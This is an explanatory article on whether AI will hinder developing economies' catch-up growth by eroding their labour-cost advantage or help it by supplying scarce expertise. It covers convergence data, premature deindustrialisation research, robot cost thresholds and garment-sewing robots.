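# Will AI Help or Hinder Catch-Up Growth in Developing Economies?

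## Catch-up growth, and the two arguments about AI

Catch-up growth, which economists also call convergence, is growth that raises a poorer country's income per person relative to that of the richest countries. A country with $2,000 a head that grows by 5 per cent gains $100, while a country with $60,000 that grows by 2 per cent gains $1,200. The poorer country has still caught up a little, because the ratio between their incomes has fallen from 30 to about 29. Artificial intelligence (AI) may hinder catch-up growth by doing the work that poor countries have sold to rich ones, but it may also help by supplying skills that poor countries lack.

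Developing economies are the countries that the World Bank, an international lender to governments, classes as low- or middle-income. They are home to 6.8 billion people, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026). Economists measure catch-up against the frontier economies, which are the countries with the highest productivity.

There are two standard reasons to expect a poor country to grow faster than a rich one. First, capital is scarce there, so each addition should yield more. A sewing machine raises the output of a tailor who stitches by hand much more than that of a tailor who already owns two. The economist Robert Solow built this idea into a growth model in 1956. Second, copying is cheaper than inventing. A poorer economy can buy a machine or hire someone who has run it before, while a frontier economy has to discover the next process.

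### The record

For most of the twentieth century, poor countries did not catch up as expected. *Converging to Convergence* (Kremer, Willis and You, 2021) cites historical estimates that the income ratio between the richest and poorest countries rose fivefold from 1870 to 1990. Adjusted for price differences, income per person in the United States was 17 times India's in 1950 and nearly 30 times in 1990. By 2017 the ratio had fallen to 9.

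India's reversal was part of a wider one. To find when it happened, Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian (2021), in *The New Era of Unconditional Convergence*, compared each country's growth with its initial income for every starting year from 1960 to 2010, without adjusting for schools, policies or institutions. They found either divergence or no significant pattern for starting years up to 1995, but for later starting years poorer countries grew faster in all three data sets. Each country counted equally, so China and India alone could not produce the result. Kremer and colleagues, using ten-year periods, found that incomes diverged by 0.5 per cent a year in 1985–95 and converged by 0.7 per cent a year in 2005–15.

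Patel and colleagues calculate that, at the pace of 2000–2019, the average developing country needs about 170 years to close half the gap between its present income and the level it is heading for. The improvement in catch-up growth came mostly from poorer countries growing faster, from the worst performers to the best. The share of low-income countries whose economies shrank over the decade also fell, from 42 per cent in the 1980s to 16 per cent in the 2010s, but Kremer and colleagues find that excluding such cases makes little difference to the recent trend. Countries in the middle of the income range, with roughly 8 to 34 per cent of American income per person, grew fastest.

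It is less clear why the change came when it did. Economists in the 1990s had found that poor countries caught up only when compared with countries that had similar schooling and policy, so those with bad schools and bad policy had little reason to expect to catch up. Kremer and colleagues show that schooling, policies and institutions in poorer countries then moved towards those of rich ones. They do not claim to have shown that this caused the faster growth, and they allow that the faster growth could be "a blip", perhaps a product of high commodity prices, though the pattern remains when they leave out resource-rich countries.

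The 2020s have strengthened the case that catch-up growth was a blip. The World Bank's June *Global Economic Prospects* (2026) puts growth in emerging market and developing economies at 3.6 per cent in 2026, down from 4.4 per cent in 2025. (This group includes some high-income countries, such as Saudi Arabia and Poland.) Advanced economies are growing at only 1.5 per cent, but the comparison overstates how much the poorer group is catching up, because its population is growing faster and China and India account for much of its total growth. The World Bank (2026) expects that by 2028 developing economies other than those two will have gone nearly a decade without narrowing the gap in income per person.

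These totals pool groups of countries at market exchange rates, so they do not strictly continue the country-by-country series above. But a count of countries points the same way. Indermit Gill, the World Bank's chief economist, writes in *Three trends that could unlock a golden decade for developing economies* that nearly one developing economy in two has failed to narrow the gap since 2019, and that a quarter will end 2026 poorer than in 2019. AI probably did not cause the stall, which began about three years before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The Bank attributes it to a series of shocks, most recently the closure of the Strait of Hormuz to oil shipping.

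### How exports turned cheap labour into growth

Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and then China caught up by selling factory goods abroad. At first, most people are poor farmers, and a firm can hire workers cheaply to make simple goods such as shirts. Because its customers are foreign, the firm can make far more than households at home could afford to buy. People leave farming for factory work, where they produce more per day. Export earnings pay for imported machinery. Workers and supervisors learn quality control and precision work, and take those skills with them when they join or start other firms. Profits from simple goods finance the production of more complex ones. Wages rise, and buyers of the simplest goods turn to the next country with cheap labor.

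South Korea moved from textiles in the 1960s to heavy industry in the 1970s and electronics in the 1980s. Its income per person rose from $67 in 1953 to about $33,000 in 2020, according to *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* (2025), a guest commentary in the online magazine AI Frontiers. China, which began growing rapidly after 1978, relied more on investment by foreign companies.

*Unconditional Convergence* (Rodrik, 2011) found that output per worker in individual manufacturing industries converges on the frontier at 3.0 to 5.6 per cent a year, even in countries whose economies as a whole do not converge. A small manufacturing sector cannot raise incomes across a large economy, but exporting lets the sector outgrow its home market, so fast catch-up in factories can become fast catch-up in national income.

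Cheap labour was never enough. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The End of Convergence*, Zongyuan Zoe Liu stresses that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan also had capable states and an alliance with the United States, which gave them aid, technology and access to its market, and tolerated their protectionism because of the Cold War.

Nor is a low wage the same thing as cheap labour. What a buyer cares about is unit labour cost: the wage divided by output per worker, or the labour cost of one unit of product. The AI Frontiers commentary contrasts a garment worker on $3 a day with an American on $150 and treats the advantage as inevitable. It depends on how much each of them makes. With invented figures for output:

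| Worker | Daily wage | Shirts per day | Labour cost per shirt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American, well-equipped factory | $150 | 50 | $3.00 |
| Low-wage country, old machines and power cuts | $3 | 1 | $3.00 |
| Low-wage country, modern factory | $3 | 10 | $0.30 |

In the middle row, low productivity cancels the fiftyfold wage gap, so the factory saves nothing on labour. In the bottom row, it saves $2.70 a shirt. If that saving exceeds shipping, tariffs and the other costs of distance, the country has a labour-cost advantage. Exporters could also grow rich without losing their customers, because if the wage triples to $9 while output triples to 30 shirts, labour still costs 30 cents a shirt.

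Services became a second route once telephone and internet links were cheap. India, with many English speakers and low costs, took in outsourced work such as call handling and software testing. TechCentral, a South African news site, calls this the "India model" to compare it with China's. The jobs need more education than sewing does and pay two to four times a manufacturing wage, by the AI Frontiers commentary's estimate. Other countries followed India, including Kenya, which is seeking a million outsourcing jobs in five years, and Pakistan. Pakistan's exports of information technology and communications services have reached $4.2 billion, or 46 per cent of its services exports, according to Mutaher Khan's *A tale of two paths and AI* (Dawn, 2026).

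### Three technologies under one name

People who argue about AI and development are often talking about different machines.

- Chatbots and agents are forms of generative AI, which produces text, computer code or images on request. An agent goes further, planning and carrying out a series of steps with tools such as software or web search. These systems compete with call centres and programmers, and they can also advise a nurse or a shopkeeper.
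- Predictive models forecast an outcome or assign a score: tomorrow's rain, a borrower's risk of default, the likelihood that an X-ray shows tuberculosis. Most of the gains so far visible in developing countries' public services come from these, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026).
- AI-controlled robots use trained models to see and handle physical things. Most of the industrial robots that factories installed in past decades only repeat programmed movements, so studies of those machines are an imperfect guide to robots that can cope with limp cloth or a bin of loose parts.

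AI's success at one task doesn't show that it will succeed at a very different one. A chatbot might replace a call-centre worker even if no robot can replace a seamstress, and AI might give farmers good weather forecasts even if chatbots give poor medical advice.

### The erosion argument

The pessimistic case is that AI removes the labour-cost advantage on which export-led growth depends. It has four premises.

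1. Poor countries have caught up mainly by exporting what cheap labour makes.
2. AI and robots shrink labour's part in the cost of those exports.
3. Buyers therefore produce at home, or wherever automation works best, and order less from low-wage entrants.
4. No other route employs as many people at rising productivity.

An early scholarly version of this argument, Korinek and Stiglitz's *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021), starts from developing countries' reliance on abundant labour and natural resources for their place in world trade. The World Bank's *From predictions to practice* (2026) raises the same danger if the productivity gains from AI stay concentrated in wealthy economies. The AI Frontiers commentary adds two mechanisms. Automation raises the capital needed to enter manufacturing, since a poor country can no longer start a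 garment factory with little capital if the factory needs AI-guided cutting systems. Automated factories also train fewer workers, so skills no longer spread through the economy as they used to. Khan expects services to suffer sooner than manufacturing, and concedes that moving factories back to wealthy countries has proved difficult so far because production in developing countries is still much cheaper.

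The historical premise fits the famous cases better than it fits the broad convergence after 2000. Liu attributes the growth of 2000–2015 to commodity booms and capital inflows as well as to factories joining international supply chains. Khan notes that a third of the 34 economies that have reached high-income status since 1990 joined the European Union or discovered oil. A country that grew by exporting copper has less to lose from sewing robots than a garment exporter such as Bangladesh.

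Cheaper automation also does not necessarily lead to lost orders. The saving has to be large enough to change where firms produce, and a firm can install the same robot in Vietnam. Liu thinks catching up is getting harder for reasons that include security rivalry and climate rules, so a fall in orders would not by itself show that AI was responsible.

Even without AI, Dani Rodrik and Joseph Stiglitz doubt that manufacturing can do for today's poor countries what it did for East Asia. The economics blogger Noah Smith disagrees in Noahpinion's *Do poor countries need a new development strategy?*, pointing to Bangladesh, which has tripled its income per person since 1995 with a strategy centred on garment exports. Smith also separates growth from employment, since a factory full of robots still earns money abroad, and its owners and engineers spend some of it locally. Because catch-up is measured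 by average income, a country could in principle lose the factory jobs and keep catching up, with much of the gain going to a few people. Smith grants that such a factory would do little to train the workforce.

### The expertise argument

The optimistic case also has four premises.

1. A shortage of skills and know-how holds productivity down.
2. AI supplies much of it cheaply.
3. Firms and public services can get it and use it.
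4. Enough of the gain stays in the country.

The main advocate of the argument that AI can help catch-up growth is the World Bank, in its *World Development Report 2026*, directed by Gaurav Nayyar. Poor countries have too few doctors, farm advisers, business specialists and skilled officials, and training more can take generations. With AI, a less trained worker might do part of a specialist's job. For example, a junior health worker might screen medical images. When it launched the report, the World Bank (2026) said AI could do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, but only if governments first close gaps in electricity, connectivity, skills and institutions.

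The growth record gives the shortage premise some support. Kremer and colleagues found that many of the policies that predicted growth in the 1980s no longer did by 2005, while the relationship between growth and human capital, including schooling, persisted. This is a correlation, and schooling may give a workforce more than answers to questions. But if missing skills stop a country from copying the most advanced economies, a cheap substitute for some of those skills should help. The country would still have to get the substitute into use and keep the proceeds. The most advanced models belong to a handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China, and a clinic or firm that becomes more productive with a rented model pays part of the gain to the model's owner.

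### Both could be true

The two arguments concern largely different parts of an economy. A country could lose call-centre contracts in its capital and gain better diagnosis in its villages in the same year. In its report, the World Bank makes the case for cheap expertise but also says that countries reliant on outsourced office work face growing pressure from automation. The balance of gains and losses will differ between a garment exporter, a software exporter and a farming country that exports little of either.

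Both arguments also apply to export factories. If AI improves maintenance and scheduling at a Bangladeshi plant, output per worker rises and unit labour cost falls, which counteracts the loss of cost advantage that robots elsewhere might cause.

The optimistic premises imply only that incomes in poor countries will rise, but catch-up requires them to rise faster than at the frontier, where people use AI too. If AI adds 10 per cent to output in Kenya and 15 per cent in Germany, Kenya becomes richer but falls further behind. The argument therefore holds only if the gains are proportionally larger where expertise is scarcer, by enough to offset slower adoption and less extensive use.

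## Premature deindustrialisation before AI

The erosion argument assumes that poor countries caught up through factory exports, and that nothing else can employ as many people at rising productivity. Economists disputed both assumptions well before generative AI appeared, because manufacturing was already becoming less important in countries that had never had much of it.

Nearly every country that grows rich deindustrialises. Factories first draw workers off the farms. Later, households spend more of their money on services and each factory worker makes more goods, so the share of workers in factories falls. In premature deindustrialisation, this fall begins while the country is still poor, and manufacturing's share of jobs or output peaks at a lower level, and at a lower income, than in countries that industrialised earlier.

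Manufacturing can grow even as its share of jobs falls. If a country's workforce grows from 10 million to 15 million while its factory workforce grows from 2 million to 2.4 million, manufacturing's share of jobs drops from 20 to 16 per cent. Its share of jobs can also fall much faster than its share of output. In the United States, manufacturing's share of jobs fell from about a quarter in the 1950s to less than a tenth by the early 2010s, but its share of output, at constant prices, hardly changed.

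### A lower peak, reached sooner

The best-known measurement comes from the Harvard economist Dani Rodrik. Rodrik (2016), in *Premature deindustrialization*, took data on 42 rich and poor countries from about 1950 to the early 2010s and fitted an equation of this form:

*share = a · ln(income) + b · (ln income)² + c · ln(population) + d · (ln population)² + country effect + period effect*

Because *a* is positive and *b* is negative, manufacturing's share rises with income, peaks where ln(income) equals −*a*/(2*b*), and then falls. The country effect accounts for lasting differences between countries, such as geography. The period effect measures how much the share in a given decade differs from the share before 1960, for a country with the same income and population.

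Those period effects became steadily more negative. After 2000, manufacturing's share of jobs in the average country was 11.7 percentage points lower than its income and population would have implied in the 1950s. The share of output was 3.5 to 5.9 points lower, depending on the sample. Rodrik then let the income curve itself change after 1990, to see whether the peak had moved:

| | Before 1990 | After 1990 |
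| --- | --- | --- |
| Peak share of jobs | 21.5% | 18.9% |
| Income per person at that peak | $11,048 | $4,273 |
| Peak share of output | 27.9% | 24.1% |
| Income per person at that peak | $47,099 | $20,537 |

(Incomes are in 1990 international dollars, which allow for price differences between countries.)

Manufacturing's peak share of jobs fell by less than 3 percentage points, but countries now reach that peak at less than 40 per cent of the earlier income level. The drop in income level is well supported, because the 95 per cent confidence intervals for the two incomes are far apart. The result for output is much less certain. Its confidence intervals overlap, and the earlier output peak is extrapolated beyond the data, since none of the 42 countries had an income as high as $47,099.

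Asia largely escaped premature deindustrialisation. *Premature Deindustrialization* (Rodrik, 2015), a draft of the same study, breaks the period effects down by region. In 11 Asian economies, manufacturing's share of jobs after 2000 was about what income and population predicted, and its share of output was 4.4 percentage points higher than predicted. In Latin America, the share of jobs was 13.1 points lower than predicted, compared with 9.6 points lower in developed countries. Sub-Saharan Africa, excluding Mauritius, lost 3.5 points compared with the 1960s, from a low starting point.

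Countries that mainly export manufactures also did better, but more clearly in output than in jobs. Rodrik found no significant fall in manufacturing's share of output where manufactures made up more than 75 per cent of exports, but a fall of 12.3 points elsewhere. Manufacturing's share of jobs fell by 8.9 points in the first group and 12.0 points in the second. In another data set, which covers more countries but starts in 1970, it fell by almost the same amount in both groups. The comparison cannot show that exporting protected factories, because a country that has kept its factories is more likely to count as an exporter of manufactures.

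Asia's later starters may also be at risk of premature deindustrialisation. Taguchi and Tsukada (2022), in *Premature Deindustrialization Risk in Asian Latecomer Developing Economies*, found that the risk was higher in South Asia than in Southeast Asia, and higher in countries that import more manufactures than they export.

### Trade, machines and slow adoption

Rich countries lost factory jobs largely because their factories became more productive. If a country makes its own fridges, and each worker starts making twice as many while the price halves, households buy more fridges, but not twice as many, so the factories need fewer workers. In rich countries, output held up while factory jobs disappeared. The least skilled workers lost out. In 40 countries, most of them European, manufacturing's share of low-skilled employment fell by 4 percentage points between 1995 and 2009, while its share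 of high-skilled employment rose slightly.

Rodrik argues that this cannot explain the poorer countries, where manufacturing's share of output fell too. A small country sells at the world price. If its factories improve, they can sell more abroad without driving that price down, so they should be hiring. In Rodrik's model, manufacturing's share of jobs in such a country rises only if:

*productivity growth in factories − productivity growth in the rest of the economy > fall in the relative world price of manufactures*

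Manufacturing can lose workers even when its productivity grows faster than productivity in the rest of the economy. Suppose factory productivity grows by 3 per cent a year, productivity elsewhere in the country grows by 1 per cent, and the relative price of manufactures falls by 4 per cent. The factories' 2-point lead in productivity growth is too small to offset the fall in price, so manufacturing sheds workers.

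Rodrik describes such countries as having "imported" deindustrialisation. The prices they face for manufactured goods may fall because of better machines elsewhere, because of China's expansion, or because they cut their own tariffs, as most of Latin America did in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Trade and technology are therefore hard to separate, because a labour-saving machine in Germany can make Ghana's imports cheaper. Rodrik concludes that trade probably mattered more than technology in developing countries. He bases this on his model and on which countries deindustrialised most, since his regressions do not isolate either cause.

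Fujiwara and Matsuyama (2024) show in *A Technology-Gap Model of 'Premature' Deindustrialization* that the same pattern can arise without trade.

1. Productivity grows fastest in farming, more slowly in manufacturing and slowest in services.
2. People want some of all three and do not readily swap one for another, so a sector that improves quickly needs a shrinking share of the workforce.
3. Workers therefore leave farms for factories and services, and later leave factories for services. Manufacturing's share rises and then falls.
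4. Poorer countries adopt each sector's technology late. If this adoption lag had the same effect everywhere in the economy, a poor country would simply repeat a rich country's path some decades later, with the same peak at the same income.
5. The lag holds back some sectors more than others. If a country is furthest behind in farming and least behind in manufacturing, a few factory workers can meet its demand for goods, while its unproductive farms hold on to many people. Manufacturing then peaks at a lower share and a lower income.

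The pattern still appears when Fujiwara and Matsuyama add trade to the model. In their account, a small factory sector results from late adoption, and moving people into factories would not fix the delay.

Generative AI did not cause any of this, since Rodrik's data end a decade before ChatGPT appeared. AI could still make the trend worse by lowering prices, given the price condition above. If AI makes factories in China or Germany more productive and they cut their prices, factories in poorer countries are worse off even if no buyer moves its orders elsewhere. A poor country could offset this by using the same technology in its own factories. In the technology-gap model, the effect depends on where poor countries use AI. If it helps their farms catch up more than their factories, farms need fewer workers and manufacturing's share of jobs rises.

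### Was manufacturing special?

Losing factory jobs early slows catch-up only if those jobs were better for growth than the alternatives. Factories employed people with little schooling and sold abroad, and their productivity seemed to catch up with the frontier even where the rest of the economy's did not. *Unconditional Convergence in Manufacturing* (Rodrik, 2013) estimates the rate of catch-up at 2.9 per cent a year across 118 countries. At that rate, a country whose factory workers produce a tenth as much as those at the frontier would reach more than a third of the frontier level in 28 years.

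Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi (2026) dispute this in a reassessment also titled *Unconditional Convergence in Manufacturing*. They examined 68 countries from 1990 to 2018 and found no evidence that manufacturing converges. Their point estimate implies that the same country would rise from 10 to 11 per cent of the frontier in 28 years, and it is statistically indistinguishable from no convergence. Market services, such as shops, transport and finance, did converge, but slowly. In those, the country would rise from 10 to 14 per cent over the same period.

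The choice of countries and years does not explain the disagreement. For the same 48 countries between 1995 and 2005, the United Nations data that Rodrik used show the productivity gap closing by 1.8 per cent a year, while data from the University of Groningen show it widening by 1.0 per cent.

The Groningen and UN figures differ mainly in which workers they include. The Groningen data are meant to cover everyone who works in manufacturing, including the self-employed and people in unregistered workshops. The UN figures come from surveys that often leave out small or unregistered firms. These surveys covered fewer than half of manufacturing workers in more than 40 per cent of the 30 mostly poorer countries that Herrendorf and colleagues checked.

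Rodrik had limited his 2013 claim to formal manufacturing, but Herrendorf and colleagues doubt even that version, because registered firms also hire workers off the books and probably leave them out of their survey answers. If a factory with 100 workers stops reporting 20 of them, its output per reported worker rises by 25 per cent with no change in its actual output or workforce. Measured productivity did tend to grow faster where survey coverage shrank. When Herrendorf and colleagues dropped the countries with the largest falls in coverage, the convergence in the UN data was no longer statistically significant. A smaller sample also gives less precise estimates, so the reversal across the same 48 countries is stronger evidence.

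These findings undercut the idea that any manufacturing job helps a country catch up with the frontier. They do less to weaken the case for exporting, because the Groningen averages combine export plants with roadside workshops and can stagnate even while the export plants catch up. The data also begin in 1990, after South Korea and Taiwan had done much of their industrialising.

It is hard to argue, however, that factories have been the main route to catch-up growth in the decades since then. Herrendorf and colleagues studied the 31 countries where output per worker was less than a fifth of the American level in 1990. They found essentially no correlation between the share of workers in manufacturing in 1990 and productivity growth up to 2018. Countries that raised that share did not grow significantly faster either.

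The same data partly support the technology-gap model. Poor countries are furthest behind in farming, as the model requires. But the model reproduces Rodrik's figures only if poor countries are also least behind in manufacturing. In 1990 they were about equally far behind in manufacturing and market services, and by 2018 they were further behind in manufacturing.

### Factories that grow without hiring

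Deindustrialisation may also have stopped. *A manufacturing renaissance?* (Kruse, Mensah and colleagues, 2021) studied 51 economies from 1990 to 2018 and found that deindustrialisation was widespread until the early 2000s and then reversed. After allowing for income and population, manufacturing's share of jobs rose in many low-income countries in Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. Rodrik's data ended about six years earlier and included only 11 countries in sub-Saharan Africa, so they could capture little of this rise.

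The published version, *A manufacturing (re)naissance?*, notes that the growth in African manufacturing jobs seems to have come from unregistered firms taking on workers. Someone who leaves a farm to weld gates in a yard now works in manufacturing, but not necessarily for a firm that exports, trains people or catches up with the frontier.

*Africa's Manufacturing Puzzle* (Diao, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) tracks individual manufacturing firms in Tanzania from 2008 to 2016 and in Ethiopia from 1996 to 2017. The larger firms did well on productivity but did not expand employment, while the small firms hired workers but hardly became more productive. This would explain how a country can gain manufacturing jobs while the sector as a whole fails to catch up.

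Diao and colleagues found that large factories in Ethiopia and Tanzania, where labour is plentiful and cheap, rely on machinery far more heavily than the countries' incomes or supplies of labour and capital would suggest. This is in line with how manufacturing technology has developed worldwide. The problem extends beyond Africa. *Industrial Development*, a review of the research by Amodio, Poschke and colleagues (2026), reports that manufacturing output has grown faster than manufacturing employment in many late industrialisers.

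A country whose large factories were never going to hire many people has fewer jobs to lose to automation than the erosion argument implies. Bangladesh, with its large garment workforce, has more jobs at risk than Ethiopia.

### Growth through services at home

Rodrik made the case for manufacturing in a 2011 column, "The Manufacturing Imperative", but has since changed his mind. In *How I Became a Manufacturing Skeptic* (2026), he argues that copying East Asia would give most poor countries, at best, a few productive export firms and a workforce that gains little from them. Factories once needed only modest skills, infrastructure and government capacity. Competing abroad, or with Chinese goods at home, now takes capabilities that poor countries lack because they are poor.

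Mexico is the main example. Its manufactured exports have grown more than tenfold since it joined a free-trade area with the United States and Canada in 1994, yet its productivity has declined. The case is striking because few countries had better access to a rich market. But it is only one case, and the column does not rule out other reasons for Mexico's poor growth.

Developing economies may not gain the factory jobs that China loses. Chinese manufacturing employs 31 million fewer people than in 2011, and those jobs will not necessarily move elsewhere, according to Rodrik's lecture slides, *Towards a New Growth Model* (2026).

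Rodrik estimates that 1.5 billion of the developing world's two billion workers are in jobs that neither require a university education nor face foreign competition. They are subsistence farmers, street vendors, cooks, shop assistants and casual labourers. Neither factories nor exported services will employ most of them, so the column's alternative is for governments to try to make them more productive in the jobs they have. The slides list programmes of this kind, including a shorter supply chain for street vendors in Bogotá and software for community health workers in India.

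Rodrik used to object that domestic services cannot grow much faster than local incomes. A garment factory that doubles its output can sell the extra shirts abroad, but a barber who learns to cut hair twice as fast needs twice as many customers from the same town. Rodrik now argues that services and incomes can rise together, as a growing middle class pays for better services and the people who provide them join it. The column cites research by Tianyu Fan, Michael Peters and Fabrizio Zilibotti, who attribute India's growth chiefly to productivity gains in local consumer services such as shops and hotels, not to its better-known software and call-centre exports.

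If that is right, poor countries do have another way to employ many people at rising productivity, contrary to the erosion argument. But it may be slow. At the rate of services convergence that Herrendorf and colleagues measured, a poor country would remain far behind for generations, and Rodrik expects growth under the new model to be lower but more widely shared than under the old one.

In *The real choice confronting developing countries* (2026), Ravi Venkatesan replies that AI could speed it up, and complains that Rodrik largely leaves AI out. Venkatesan chairs the Global Energy Alliance for People and Planet and sits on the board of the software company ServiceNow. Rodrik's column does mention AI tools for small businesses, and the slides suggest that AI, unlike earlier automation, could give more workers the skills and experience they lack. They disagree mostly about how much to expect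 from AI.

Venkatesan argues that a vegetable seller who uses AI on her phone to forecast demand could double her earnings in 18 months, and that farmers with a digital adviser can raise their productivity by 30 per cent on average. In Venkatesan's view, small workshops could also use AI for quality control and planning, and so reach productivity levels once open only to large factories. The article cites no studies for these figures. Part of the vendor's gain would come from customers who would otherwise have bought from other stalls. Better forecasts would reduce spoilage, which benefits everyone, but this is unlikely to double the earnings of a whole street of vendors. Venkatesan also concedes that online platforms could take the extra profit in fees.

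The article's factory example supports the erosion argument more than it weakens it. Venkatesan writes that a garment factory using AI to check quality and plan production needs 50 workers instead of 500, and that such factories already operate in Bangladesh and Vietnam. He expects cheaper clothes and higher output to create enough work in supply and distribution to re-employ the other 450. That would require nine new jobs outside the factory for every one left inside it, and he gives no evidence that this has happened anywhere.

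## When a machine removes a wage advantage

The second premise of the erosion argument is that AI and robots reduce labour's share of the cost of producing poor countries' exports. Whether those countries then lose orders depends on how cheap the machines become, since a robot that costs less than an American worker may still cost far more than a Malawian worker.

### Two thresholds

*The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), a post by the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, gives a stylised example in which a robot costs $50,000 a year to own and run and replaces one worker. In Seattle that worker costs $65,000 a year, so the employer would save $15,000 by using the robot. In Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, a worker costs $2,000, so the employer would lose $48,000.

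The post uses these figures to explain why poor countries will automate later. They also help to show when work would move between countries. For the same quantity of output, a firm in a rich country will:

- automate a job at home if *machine cost < home wage*
- bring a job back from abroad if *machine cost < foreign unit labour cost + transport + tariffs + cost of delay*

The robot is already cheap enough to replace the Seattle worker. Suppose a worker in Lilongwe produces a quarter as much as the robot, so that matching its output takes four people and $8,000 in wages, and that transport, tariffs and delay add $5,000. The work returns to Seattle only when the robot costs less than $13,000 a year, which is 74 per cent below its present cost. If machine costs halve every three years, a rate the post uses as an illustration, that takes about six years. Until then, the robot replaces workers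 in Seattle but not imports from Lilongwe. A new tariff would shorten the wait by raising the threshold.

Poor countries can lose out well before the robot gets that cheap. Suppose the job is still in Seattle and the firm is considering moving it to Lilongwe, which would save $52,000 a year without the robot. The robot cuts the annual cost of staying from $65,000 to $50,000, so moving would save only $37,000. If setting up abroad costs the equivalent of $40,000 a year, a firm that would have moved now stays. This is called forgone offshoring. Malawi never gets the factory, so no closure appears in the data.

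### More sales, and robots abroad

Automation in rich countries can also lead them to buy more from poor ones. A carmaker that automates its welding can cut prices and sell more cars, and each car needs a bundle of wiring that people in a poorer country may assemble by hand. Suppose the carmaker uses 100 million parts a year and buys half of them abroad. If its output rises by 20 per cent and the foreign share falls to 45 per cent, it imports 54 million parts, 4 million more than before. If the foreign share falls to 40 per cent, it imports 48 million, 2 million fewer than before.

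Coefficient Giving's post accepts that this effect is real but argues that it is unlikely to help factories in poor countries much. If robots take over most physical production, the extra demand will go mainly to minerals, energy and tourism. The post also says the outlook changes if AI automates only office work, because countries with many young people could then specialise in making physical goods for export.

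Factories in poor countries can buy robots too. In the Lilongwe example, a local factory would do so only when the robot costs less than the $8,000 in wages it saves. The work returns to Seattle when the robot's cost falls to $13,000, so a robot that could do the entire job would favour the factory nearest the customer. But today's robots do only part of the work in most factories, and lower wages for the rest still favour poor countries.

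Chinese wages are high enough to justify many robots but far below American wages. By automating, Chinese factories can keep orders for simple goods that would otherwise have moved to a poorer country as wages rose. A newcomer such as Ethiopia then loses the chance to win those orders, even though no production has returned to a rich country.

China is buying robots on a scale that makes this plausible. Factories worldwide installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, up 11 per cent, according to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body. China accounted for 59 per cent of them. The country figures come from IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*:

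| Country | Robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China | 354,000 | +20% |
| United States | almost 38,500 | +12% |
| Japan | 36,219 | −19% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% |
| Germany | under 25,000 | −8% |
| India | almost 10,500 | +15% |
| Mexico | under 5,200 | −7% |

"Europe is moving ahead more slowly" (Popa, 2026) reports that robot installations in the European Union fell by 11 per cent. The IFR expects global installations to reach 806,000 in 2029, partly because governments want factories back in high-wage countries, where plants need more automation.

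Few of China's new robots compete with garment workers. The electronics, car, and metal and machinery industries installed 72 per cent of the robots, according to figures in Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026).

Factories that do leave China may take robots with them. The robot maker Epson says in VietNamNet's *Factory relocation from China fuel rapid Vietnam industrial robot market growth* that such moves have made Vietnam Southeast Asia's fastest-growing market for industrial robots. Vietnam gains the exports, but probably fewer jobs per factory than China gained a generation ago.

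### Electronics and shoes

Electronics assembly is already partly automated. Fang, Tao and Li (2026), in *Capability Thresholds and Manufacturing Topology*, estimate that robots can do about 95 per cent, by value, of the work of picking and placing rigid components, but 30 to 50 per cent of the work with flexible cables, tight connectors and parts that need careful pushing. These latter tasks account for much of the industry's manual labour.

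AI-controlled robots are now in trials on electronics lines. At one large Chinese manufacturer, a robot completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error, its maker says in Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026). That is about one task every 13 seconds, but an eight-hour trial gives little evidence about whether a robot can run for months.

The best-known failure was in shoemaking. Adidas opened two highly automated "Speedfactories", one in Germany and one near Atlanta, to make running shoes close to its customers. Each was meant to make about 500,000 of the roughly 400 million pairs the company sold each year. In 2019 Adidas announced that it would close both, and it transferred some of the technology to suppliers in Asia, where wages were lower. This is the reverse of what the erosion argument predicts.

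The Speedfactories predate today's AI-controlled robots, so their failure doesn't show that a new attempt would fail. But the big brands have not left Asia. Nike has recently increased its sourcing from Vietnam, already its largest manufacturing base, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *Nike boosts sourcing from Vietnam as manufacturing share rises* (2026).

### Why cloth is hard for robots

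Industrial sewing machines already stitch quickly and precisely, but someone first has to lift one piece of cloth off a pile, smooth it and line it up with another. This is hard for robots because cloth stretches, folds and slides when gripped, while a metal panel keeps its shape. Fabrics also differ, so silk behaves differently from denim. Lou Lingtong, a manager at the Chinese robot maker Aitu, compares handling fabric to picking up tofu, because too much force deforms it and too little lets it drop. In 2016 the American company Sewbo had a robot sew a T-shirt by stiffening the cloth first and softening it again afterwards.

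Aitu, which belongs to the world's largest maker of industrial sewing machines, uses AI to handle ordinary soft cloth. It launched a sewing robot called Aini in October 2026. Aini combines cameras and touch sensors with a model trained on about 100,000 hours of sewing data, so it can adjust its grip and correct wrinkles as it works, according to *被“00后”抛弃的流水线，正在押注机器人* (易, 2026).

The robots have improved quickly. Aitu's 2025 prototype worked at 18 to 19 per cent of a person's speed, and by August 2026 the company was reporting 35 to 40 per cent (王 and 陆, 2026, *机器人会“踩”缝纫机了 一台顶两三个人*). Peacebird, a Chinese fashion company that uses the robots on shirt cuffs and collars, now reports 50 to 70 per cent. Nearly all of these numbers come from Aitu or its customers.

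Aitu's chief executive also says that one robot working around the clock does the work of two or three people (朱, 贺 and 许, 2026, *巧手机器人齐上阵 智能缝制提质增效*). That looks slightly high, because at 50 to 70 per cent of human speed, a robot does in 24 hours what a person does in 12 to 17, or about one and a half to two eight-hour shifts.

*时装厂来了机器人裁缝* (叶, 2026) places cuffs and collars in the simplest class of sewing operations, which makes up more than 70 per cent of garment work. Robots that mastered this whole class would therefore change the industry, even if they could not do harder tasks such as fitting a zip. They are still some way from mastering it. Aini struggles with mesh, folded edges and three-dimensional seams, and technicians still have to set it up and deal with errors. It may also need retraining for a new style or fabric, which is a serious handicap in fashion.

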